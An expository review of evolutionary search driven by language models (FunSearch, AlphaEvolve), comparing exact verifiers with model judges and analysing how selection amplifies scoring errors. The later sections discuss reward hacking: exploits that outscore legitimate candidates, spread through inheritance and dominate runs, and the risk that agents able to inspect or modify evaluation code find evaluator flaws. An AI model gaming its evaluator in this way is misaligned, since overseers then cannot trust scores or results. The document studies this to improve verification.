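# Exact verifiers and model judges as the score in evolutionary search by language models

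## How language models search by selection, and what can score a candidate

In evolutionary search, a computer program makes many variants of existing solutions to a problem, scores them, keeps the better ones and makes new variants from those. For decades the variants came from random changes, or from rules that someone had to design for each problem. Since about 2023 researchers have used large language models to make the variants. The models' training on human-written code lets them produce edits that a programmer might try. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, made the approach well known, and open-source versions such as OpenEvolve followed.

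The method suits problems that are "hard to solve" but "easy to evaluate", in the words of the paper that introduced FunSearch, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). For example, mathematicians can take decades to find a large object with some rare property, while a computer may need a second to confirm that a given object has it.

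In these systems, a language model generates outputs, called candidates, and an evaluator gives each one a score used for selection. In the mathematical discoveries of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the evaluator was an ordinary program that counted or measured something. The evaluator can also be a second language model that reads each candidate and rates its novelty or its fitness for publication, and the search runs the same way on that score.

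### The loop

The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that evolves programs. A person supplies a starting program, which can be trivial, and an evaluation function. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. The language model replies with an edit, usually a passage of code to find and its replacement. The system applies the edit, runs the resulting child program through the evaluator, stores the child and its score in the database, and repeats the process.

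The language model stays the same throughout the search while the database grows, so earlier results can influence later proposals only through the prompt. FunSearch typically shows the model two earlier programs in rising order of score, with names ending in v0 and v1, followed by an empty function whose name ends in v2 for the model to fill in. In AlphaEvolve, the evaluator can also return a written diagnosis of what went wrong. According to Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, the system appends this diagnosis to later prompts.

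A small example comes from *PatternBoost* (2024), which uses it to explain a related method. The task is to connect as many pairs of points as possible without making a triangle, meaning three points all connected to one another. Mathematicians call the points vertices, the connections edges and the whole structure a graph. In a version with ten vertices, a candidate is a short program that outputs a list of edges. The evaluator runs the program, checks all 120 triples of vertices, and rejects the graph if any triple forms a triangle. Otherwise the score is the number of edges.

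The starting program makes one vertex a hub and connects it to the other nine, for a score of 9. Suppose the model's first edit uses two hubs and connects both to the other eight vertices and to each other. This gives 17 edges, but the two hubs form a triangle with every other vertex, so the evaluator rejects the graph. A second edit omits the edge between the hubs and scores 16. The next prompt therefore contains the programs that scored 9 and 16, and the pattern is easy to continue. Three hubs give 21 edges, four give 24, five give 25, and six give 24 again. A theorem Willem Mantel stated in 1907 gives the maximum for n vertices as n²/4, rounded down, so 25 is the best possible score.

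The evaluator in this run rejected the 17-edge graph, although deleting a single edge would have made it legal. Searches often go faster with partial credit. The score in *PatternBoost* is the number of edges minus twice the number of triangles, so that graph, which has eight triangles, would score 17 − 16 = 1. The penalty is just big enough to ensure that no graph with a triangle can have the top score, since deleting an edge from a triangle lowers the edge count by one and the penalty by at least two. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* likewise recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it lacks a rich enough score of this kind.

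The inputs the evaluator tries also matter. If the winning program hard-codes the number five, then on twenty vertices it produces 75 edges where 100 are possible. The score of 25 was correct for the graph, but it is little evidence that the program works as a general method. For this reason, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, ran AlphaEvolve in two modes. In "search mode", only the best object found counts. In "generalizer mode", the evaluator scores a program across a range of sizes, in the hope of finding a construction that works for all of them. Someone still has to prove that it does.

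Choosing parents is a compromise between building on the best candidates and keeping unusual ones that might lead to better programs later. FunSearch groups programs with identical scores and picks a group with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the score and T is a "temperature". A group scoring 21 is about 2.7 times as likely to supply a parent as one scoring 16 when T is 5, and about 148 times as likely when T is 1. The strength of this preference for high scores is called selection pressure. To keep variety, FunSearch also runs separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it clears the weaker half of the islands and restarts each of them from a good program on a surviving island. OpenEvolve, as *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes it, sorts programs into cells by length and by how unusual the code is, and a new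 program has to beat only the program already in its cell.

Most candidates do not lead to the winning program. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 steps each. In the mathematical tasks, the median chain of parents from the winner back to the start was six programs long, and most of the budget went into dead branches. FunSearch used on the order of a million samples to get its results, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Both compare many candidates and return the one with the highest score, so a property that the evaluator does not score can survive only by luck.

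### What a high score guarantees

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) divides any check into three parts: the claim a researcher makes, the artefact a tool runs, and the verdict the tool reports. A good tool ensures that the verdict is right for the artefact, but not that the artefact matches the claim. The paper sorts tools by what their verdicts establish, from formal proof through numerical and statistical computation to simulation. Model judges would fit at the simulation end of this scale.

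An exact verifier accepts a candidate only if it has the stated property. FunSearch's best-known task uses one to find a large cap set, a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three sum to zero (counting modulo 3). Checking a set of 512 vectors means testing about 22 million triples in whole-number arithmetic, which requires no rounding or interpretation. Proof checkers such as Lean, which accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, are also exact verifiers. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how laboratories now use them alongside teams of AI agents. The remaining risk is the specification gap, the difference between the property the evaluator checks and the one people wanted. Eigner and colleagues mention a formal estimate in Lean with m+5 derivatives where the original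 had m+4. Lean correctly accepted the proof, but the statement it proved was different from the original.

An evaluator for packing circles into a square without overlap has to allow a tiny error, because computers round the circles' decimal coordinates. A packing with a high score may therefore still contain overlaps within that tolerance. The tolerance matters when gains are small. For example, AlphaEvolve improved one constant from 0.380926 to 0.380924, and a tolerance of a hundred-thousandth would be larger than that whole improvement. Rounding the candidate can sometimes make the check exact. In their work on matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues rounded every entry of a candidate solution to the nearest integer or half-integer before evaluating it. Conditions that must hold everywhere are harder to check, because a function that is positive at a thousand sample points may dip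 below zero between them. Georgiev and colleagues list such "leaky" checks among the loopholes that their searches found.

A proxy score measures something that stands in for the goal. FunSearch evolved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive, and scored each candidate by how many bins it used on a set of generated examples. That count was exact, but the goal was a rule that also worked on other examples, so the researchers tested the finished rules on held-out datasets, which the search had not used. On the smallest standard dataset, the evolved rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.81% for the usual "best fit" rule, and its lead grew on larger datasets. In contrast, on one programming-contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found a run whose public score rose while its score on the contest's private tests fell. A proxy may also omit part of the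 job. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) notes that a common evaluator for scheduling database transactions never checks that the schedule covers the whole workload.

Beyond this point the evaluator is a model judge, a language model that rates or ranks candidates. Some judges use a rubric. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer inside the research loop marked each draft paper separately on several criteria. It re-ran the drafts, reproduced their numbers, and gave 5 for verifiability every time. Novelty got 2 or 3, and generality and clarity got 2. Separate marks show where a total comes from, but only the verifiability mark here rested on a re-run. The others record only this judge's opinion under the instructions it was given. The distinction matters because a re-run can miss serious faults. The most serious one the reviewer found was in a draft whose figures came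 out identical on the re-run, but whose abstract presented an improvement that scrambled control data produced just as well.

A model judge provides the weakest guarantee when it is asked for an overall opinion, such as which of fifty research ideas is the most novel or whether a finished paper deserves acceptance. A high score means only that the model preferred the candidate. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, reports that machine-generated ideas can look original as written but weaken when someone implements them, and that they weaken more than human ideas do. Such ratings are called judged fitness when they decide which candidates survive and reproduce.

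This ranking orders scoring methods by the strength of their guarantees. An exact check of a trivial property is of little use, and an engineer would often prefer a good proxy for a property that matters.

### Correct, new, important

The 25-edge graph passes its exact check with the best possible score, but the result is more than a century old and no journal would publish it. Correctness, novelty and importance are separate questions, and using a single score can make them easy to confuse.

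Machines are best at judging correctness, provided someone has stated the claim precisely enough to check, but often nobody has. Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of the main results in the 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 had formal versions in Lean. Even a formal proof covers only the statement it proves, and *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) points out that it doesn't support further claims in the surrounding prose.

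A machine can test whether a result is new by comparing it with a list of known results. The system in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) fetches the current records from Packomania, a public table of best-known packings, and has a packing to submit when it beats one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue more broadly that a program surpassing the best-known result on an open problem can hardly have come straight from the model's training data. Such comparisons work well for problems with a numerical record, but an idea or explanation may already exist in another field under another name. A literature search can refute a claim of novelty by finding a precedent, but finding none does not prove the claim.

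Importance usually can't be checked against a list either. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, accepts two of the system's headline results as correct improvements. One arranges 593 spheres around a central sphere in eleven dimensions, where the record had been 592 and the proven upper limit is 868. The other multiplies 4 × 4 matrices in 48 multiplications instead of 49. Some of the 48 involve complex numbers, and each of those takes three ordinary multiplications, so the total for real matrices is somewhere between 50 and 144. Davis, a computer scientist, doubts that either result matters much, but says that only specialists could settle the question. He also suspects that the methods behind the earlier 592 were more fruitful mathematics, which an evaluator that counts spheres can't measure. Importance is easier to measure in engineering. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025)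 announcement credits one evolved scheduling rule with recovering 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, a figure that is itself a measure of importance.

### Several evaluators in one search

AlphaEvolve lets users combine different kinds of evaluator. Novikov and colleagues observe that some desirable traits, such as the simplicity of a program, are hard to write into an evaluation function. Users can have separate language-model calls grade such traits, and either add the grades to the other scores to steer evolution or use them to discard candidates. Google Cloud, however, advises users against leaving the calculation of scores to the language model, and suggests measuring simplicity by counting structural elements of the code. It also warns that cruder counts fail, because a model told to minimise characters deletes the comments.

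A bad judge can do more harm when its grade is added to the score than when it only ranks candidates that have passed an exact check. Suppose a judge grades the graph programs for elegance from 0 to 10. If the search first rejects every graph with a triangle and the judge only ranks the rest, every winner is triangle-free, and the judge's mistakes can only lead to a less elegant program or a graph with fewer edges. If the search instead adds the grade to the softer score, edges minus twice triangles, a graph with 22 edges and one triangle scores 20 before the grade, five less than the best triangle-free graph, and wins if the judge grades its program six points higher.

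Much research is only partially verifiable. A reader of a machine-learning paper can re-run the code and repeat the arithmetic, but needs judgment to decide whether the comparison was well chosen, the result was read correctly and the question is interesting. It is therefore important to know whether selection still yields better research when the score is a model's opinion, or only candidates that the model rates more highly, and how much the answer changes when part of the result is checked.

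## What selection does to a score that can be wrong

In best-of-n sampling, a search generates n candidates independently, scores each once and keeps the one with the highest score. Unlike evolutionary search, it doesn't use the winners as parents for new candidates, but it is the simplest setting for seeing what happens when a search picks the maximum of scores that are sometimes wrong.

### Ordinary noise

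If candidates' true quality follows the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the best of 1,000 candidates has a quality of about 3.2 on average, and an exact score will select it. If a judge adds an error to each score, independent of quality and with the same distribution, the winner's score averages about 4.6 but its quality averages only about 2.3. The winner is the candidate with the highest sum of quality and error, and because the two vary equally here, each supplies half of the winning score on average.

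*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normally distributed errors. The share of the winner's margin over the average that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. For example, 80% of the margin is real if the standard deviation of the errors is half that of quality, and 10% is real if it is three times that of quality.

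Quality still rises with n under a noisy judge, but more slowly. In the equal-variance example it is 1.1 for the best of 10, 1.8 for the best of 100 and 2.7 for the best of 10,000, always about 71% of the quality with an exact score. The loss is much larger when measured in candidates. Picking from 1,000 candidates with the noisy judge is about as good as picking from 56 with an exact score, and matching an exact score's pick from 1,000 would take around 250,000 candidates with the noisy judge.

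*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave its name to the gap between a winner's score and its worth. The paper's simplest case has three options, each worth exactly zero. If an analyst estimates each one with a standard normal error and picks the highest estimate, that estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect disappointment even though each estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, and this still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's figures.

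Late in an evolutionary search, many candidates tend to be small edits of the same few parents, so they differ little in true quality while the judge's errors stay as large as before. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.3 and that of the errors stays at 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has a score about 3.4 above average, but its true quality is only about 0.3 above average.

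Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the first example this means halving every score. The winner's 4.6 becomes 2.3, which is the right expectation, but the order is unchanged, so the search keeps the same candidate. The adjustment changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. Better measurement would improve the choice even in this example, since averaging four ratings with independent errors would lift the winner's expected quality from 2.3 to 2.9. A model judge's repeated ratings may not be independent, in which case the gain is smaller.

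### Exploits

Suppose the score is correct for 999 of every 1,000 candidates, and the remaining one is an exploit that outscores every legitimate candidate. The search then returns an exploit whenever it generates at least one. If p is the share of exploits and n is the number of candidates, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, that is about 1% at n = 10, 63% at n = 1,000, and nearly 100% at n = 10,000.

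The table combines the two examples. It assumes that an exploit is worth as much as an average candidate, which is zero.

| Candidates compared | Quality with an exact score | Winner's score from a noisy judge | Quality with a noisy judge | Chance that an exploit wins | Quality with noise and exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
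| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Noise reduces the gain from selection, but exploits can reverse it. The last column peaks at roughly 140 candidates, then falls until the search does no better than a random pick. It falls below zero if exploits are worse than average work. The winner's score keeps rising throughout, so anyone watching only the score would think the search was going well.

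A large search is likely to turn up an exploit unless exploits are extremely rare. To keep the chance of an exploit below 5% over a million independent candidates, roughly the scale of FunSearch, exploits would have to be rarer than about one in 20 million. Spot checks can't establish a rate that low. Someone who inspects 1,000 random candidates and finds no exploit has only shown, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%. At 0.3%, a search over another 1,000 candidates would return an exploit 95% of the time.

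The judge in this example is right about 99.9% of candidates, but average accuracy doesn't limit how much worse the top-scoring candidate can be than the best one. A bound on the error for every candidate would be enough to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a short proof that if every candidate's score is within ε of its true value, choosing the top score loses at most 2ε, because the best candidate's score can be at most ε too low and the winner's at most ε too high. A small error on the tested examples gives no such bound, since optimisation may reach candidates with much larger errors.

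### Goodhart's law and the size of rare errors

Both examples are cases of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They show that if errors are independent of quality, the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

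Suppose a candidate scores 10, and its score is its quality plus an error. If quality and error are both standard normal, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times likelier than a quality of 0 with an error of 10, so very high scores indicate very good candidates. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are rare but not vanishingly rare, the likelier explanation is an ordinary candidate with a huge error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of each case. If errors are sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of candidates above a score threshold grows without bound as the threshold rises. If errors are heavy-tailed, that average falls back to what it would be without selection. The errors in the exploit example behave like an extreme heavy tail.

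El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, choosing a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and by the same formula picking the best of 1,000 requires 0.9999995, which is far higher than any judge of research achieves.

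Normally distributed errors do much less harm, but they still make a score less informative among the top candidates. In the first worked example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all candidates but only about 0.25 among the top thousandth by score, so the judge's ranking of those top candidates is a weak guide to their quality.

The bell curve also overstates what the search can achieve, because it lets quality rise without limit, and many problems have a maximum. Once a search for triangle-free graphs on ten vertices has reached the maximum of 25 edges, any further rise in score must be error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a case in which quality lies between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution. Harder selection improves quality at first, then has no effect on it, while the score keeps rising.

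It is hard to tell whether real judges have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used two reward models, which are trained to predict which of two outputs people will prefer, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. This is mildly reassuring, but the scores are only indirect evidence about the errors, and a sample of that size would usually miss an exploit that occurs once in a million sequences.

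The proofs also assume that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be violated in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and constructs a case in which large errors occur on bad candidates. The quality of the winners then falls towards zero, and falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, the opposite of what the simpler theory would suggest. This case is worth taking seriously for judged research, because a credulous reviewer may overrate a paper most where its claims have the least support.

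### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation, their name for what happens when people optimise too hard against a learned judge. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called it the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's preferences. They then selected outputs by the smaller models' scores while tracking the gold reward.

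They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n it depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gain in gold reward followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted for each judge. The α term is the gain from selecting, and the β term subtracts more and more as selection gets harder. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

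The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α is four times β, the peak comes at d = 2, which takes about 150 candidates, and the gain reaches zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. Overoptimisation is slow in n under this law because d grows only with the square root of log n. In the simple exploit model, the gain drops much more abruptly.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to selection carrying outputs outside the range on which the judge learned its preferences. They point out that noise alone cannot produce it, because under the normal-noise model gold reward would rise indefinitely with the judge's score. For example, if longer answers are better within the training data, the judge learns to reward length, and selection then favors answers that are far too long. Larger judges and more training data both reduced the problem. A larger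 generator did not make it noticeably worse, although the comparison covered only two sizes.

Later work has confirmed the general pattern in other settings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as n grows, with several reward models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that a larger n also favours candidates with overly high scores in robot control. Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different formula for reinforcement learning, where training changes the generator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that this formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

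The true reward does not always rise and then fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly general conditions the true reward from best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. It can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Where it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold. Nobody can find that point from the judge's scores alone, because those rise on both sides of it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove more abstractly that, under some conditions, strong optimisation of a fixed, slightly wrong objective ends in catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe and limited optimisation gives valuable results.

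The newest revision concerns the judge's training data. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but could not determine the scaling law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL divergence allowed to the optimiser. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so once K passes log M, selecting harder on the judge's score brings no further gain.

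The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M), and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For the smallest judge, the square root of log M fitted the peak gains with an R² of 0.992. Plain log M fitted them with an R² of 0.990, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. If the square-root law holds, increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by a factor of only about 1.4. It is unclear what M would be for a general-purpose language model that has only been prompted to act as a reviewer.

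### Checks that pass or fail

Many evaluators, such as a program's test suite, only accept or reject, and the search keeps trying until an attempt passes. Let s be the share of attempts that are correct and pass, and f the share that are wrong but pass. An accepted answer is then correct with probability s/(s + f).

If s = 0.001 and f = 0.01, an accepted answer is right about 9% of the time. Making more attempts raises the chance that some answer passes, but doesn't change the chance that an accepted answer is right.

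Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a correct answer after N independent attempts:

s/(s + f) × (1 − (1 − s − f)^N).

With these numbers, the chance that the search returns a correct answer is 0.1% after one attempt, 6% after 100 and 9% after 1,000, and it stays there. If f were zero, the chance would be 63% after 1,000 attempts and close to 100% after 10,000. Iyengar also shows that false accepts lower this chance by at most about N times their rate, where N is the number of attempts. A checker that wrongly passes one bad answer in a million therefore lowers it by at most about 0.1 percentage points in a search of 1,000 attempts, but in a search of a million attempts the limit is about 100 points, which is too loose to be useful.

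Accepted answers are least reliable on hard problems because s, the share of attempts that are correct, shrinks with difficulty, while f, the share that are wrong but accepted, need not. If f is 0.01 and every correct answer is accepted, 98% of accepted answers are right when half of all attempts are correct, but only 9% are right when one attempt in 1,000 is correct. People want large searches for problems like the second.

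*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) also shows that when a batch contains both easy and hard problems, programs accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong. Its worked model uses rates from a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. In the worked model, 58% of the problems are easy, an attempt is correct 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% on hard ones, and the tests wrongly pass a quarter of incorrect programs. Easy problems usually yield a passing program on the first attempt, so after two rejections the chance that a problem is hard rises from 42% to 97%. The third attempt then has a 21% chance of producing a wrong program that passes and a 15% chance of producing a correct one. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts,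 even when computing is free.

Measurements agree with the mathematical model. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that had passed HumanEval's original tests and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. The programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model at the time, even with unlimited attempts. Today's models would solve these exercises easily, but the ceiling follows from the algebra, so it reappears wherever s is small compared with f.

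A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight model judges. He also covers searches that keep the highest-scoring candidate instead of accepting any candidate above a pass mark. Their long-run success rate depends on the share of correct candidates at the very top of the score range. A judge can be accurate over most of that range and still give many wrong answers its highest scores.

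An exact verifier has f = 0 for the property it checks, so everything it accepts has that property, no matter how many attempts the search makes or how strongly it selects. It may wrongly reject good work, for example when a proof checker runs out of time, but Stroebl and colleagues note that this matters less because the search can generate more candidates.

An exact checker does not test whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a badly written definition makes the statement easier to prove than intended. If one attempt in 1,000 gives a proof that would still hold with the definition corrected, and one in 100 gives a proof that relies on the mistake, then only about 9% of the accepted proofs would still hold, although the checker has made no error. Making more attempts does not change that share. The practical advantage of an exact checker is that people can look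 for the mistake in one statement, which is the same for every candidate, whereas a model judge may fail in a different way on each paper it reads.

### What inheritance adds

Building on earlier winners affects luck and exploits differently. A candidate that scored 4.6 by luck but has a true quality of 2.3 passes on roughly its true quality to its offspring, but not its random error. Its inflated score stays in the database. If the system never scores the parent again, a child with a true quality of 3.0 outscores it only when the child's own error exceeds 1.6, which happens about one time in 18. The lucky parent can hold its place for a long time, though a second rating would probably show that its score was too high.

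An exploit is part of the candidate, so offspring can inherit it. Suppose one appears halfway through a run of 1,000 candidates. If each remaining candidate were sampled independently, with a 0.001 probability of containing an exploit, the remaining 500 would contain 0.5 exploits on average. If the search instead always used the top scorer as the parent, the exploit scored highest, and nine edits in ten left it intact, about 450 would contain it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the danger that one inflated score dominates the choice of parents, the trick spreads through the population, and the rest of the search becomes effectively meaningless. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) report that in one scheduling run they audited, the top 69 distinct programs all used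 the same exploit.

FunSearch's separate islands give only partial protection against programs that exploit errors in the score. An island with such a program would score well, survive whenever the system clears the weaker islands, and supply programs to seed their replacements.

Inheritance also makes complicated exploits easier to find. If an exploit needs two unusual edits and each has a chance of one in 1,000, independent sampling finds the pair about once in a million candidates. If the first edit already raises the score a little, selection keeps it, and finding the pair takes about 2,000 candidates. Honest discoveries that need several steps benefit in the same way, which is much of the reason for using evolution. A consistent bias in a judge, such as a tendency to overrate confident abstracts, works like an exploit because each generation can exaggerate the favored feature a little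 more.

### What the models assume

All three worked examples treat candidates as independent. Samples from one language model are often similar, so 1,000 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones, and inheritance makes candidates even more alike. Best-of-n is still a better guide to evolutionary search than this similarity suggests. When Oved and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens and removed the exploits, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. The advantage was larger with another language model, so the result is not general.

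The examples also assume that quality is a single number, that nobody repairs the evaluator during the run, and that s, f and p stay fixed. The last assumption is probably the weakest. The written diagnoses in AlphaEvolve's prompts help the model find real improvements and may also help it find flaws in the evaluator. Gao and colleagues did not expect their law to cover deliberate manipulation of the judge, because their models were not capable of it, and they warned that the law might break down for models that were. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes the risk as greatest when agents can inspect and modify the evaluation code. An exploit rate measured with a model that could not see the evaluator may therefore be much too low for a stronger model that can.

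## Discoveries made under exact checking

The best-known discoveries from evolutionary search by language models come from searches with an exact verifier. But the verifier usually checked only part of what made each result a discovery, and the rest came from people or earlier theorems.

### FunSearch's cap sets and packing rules

Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in dimension 8, where every vector has eight entries, contained 496 vectors. FunSearch found one with 512. Anyone with the list of vectors can check that the set is valid, but this check doesn't show whether a larger one exists.

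Romera-Paredes and colleagues also searched for related finite objects that, by an existing theorem, yield cap sets in arbitrarily high dimensions. The largest cap set in dimension n grows roughly like Cⁿ for a constant C. The objects they found raised the proven lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202, while the proven upper bound is about 2.756. Because of the theorem, checking a finite object was enough to prove a result about infinitely many dimensions.

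In bin packing, the usual best-fit rule puts each item into the fullest bin that can still hold it. The evolved rules do this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin with more room, which avoids small gaps that no later item will fill. In the largest test, with 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03% more bins than the theoretical minimum, while best fit used just under 4% more. This advantage is statistical. No theorem guarantees it, and the tests support it only for items drawn from similar distributions.

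### AlphaEvolve's matrices and spheres

In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's scheme uses 48, and is one of 14 matrix multiplication algorithms that Novikov and colleagues report improving. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the changes to the starting program took 15 mutations.

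Such a scheme forms 48 products, each of a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix and a weighted sum of entries from the second, and then combines them into the 16 entries of the answer. A program checks the scheme by multiplying everything out and comparing 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients with their required values, of which 64 are one and the rest zero. Rounding the weights makes the comparison exact. A scheme that passes is correct for every pair of matrices, so the check doesn't rely on test cases.

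Davis had objected to the complex numbers in the scheme, but in June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed it into one that uses 48 multiplications and no complex numbers. Davis also noted that, when applied repeatedly to large n × n matrices, the 48-multiplication scheme needs on the order of n^2.792 operations, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's. The best known methods need about n^2.37 but are too impractical to use.

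For the kissing problem in dimension 11, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve produce a fixed number of directions, put a sphere in each, and scored the arrangement by a loss that should be zero only for a valid configuration. The published answer consists of 593 points with whole-number coordinates, so that rounding cannot hide an overlap. Any two points are farther from each other than any point is from the centre, so they are more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, which leaves enough room for their spheres. A computer can check the distances for all 175,528 pairs without rounding.

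AlphaEvolve's record, a gain of one sphere, has since been broken. Agents reached 594 spheres on EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents submit solutions, read one another's work and discuss it. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents then built on that configuration and reached 604. In August 2026 the Station, a research environment in which agents from several model families choose their own directions, added new exact configurations of 604 spheres and theorems about their structure. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports new lower bounds in nineteen dimensions.

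### Sixty-seven problems

These headline results give little indication of how often the method works. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, both solved and unsolved, and reported the disappointing results along with the rest. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 problems, matched it in 36, and did worse in eight.

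Most of these runs used search mode, in which each candidate program is a search method. The evaluator gives the program the best construction found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials. The programs that score best early on tend to search broadly, while later ones tend to make small refinements, so the final object may come from a chain of programs that is hard to interpret. The object itself can still be checked and studied, which makes this less of a problem.

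Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. On one problem about functions, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a weak model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the weak model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

Generalizer mode produced the study's most complete result, on the finite-field Kakeya problem. In three dimensions, the problem uses a grid of points whose coordinates are integers modulo a prime p, so lines wrap around at the edges. A Kakeya set contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to build one with as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build such a set for any suitable prime, and the evaluator scored each program by the average relative size of its sets over many large primes.

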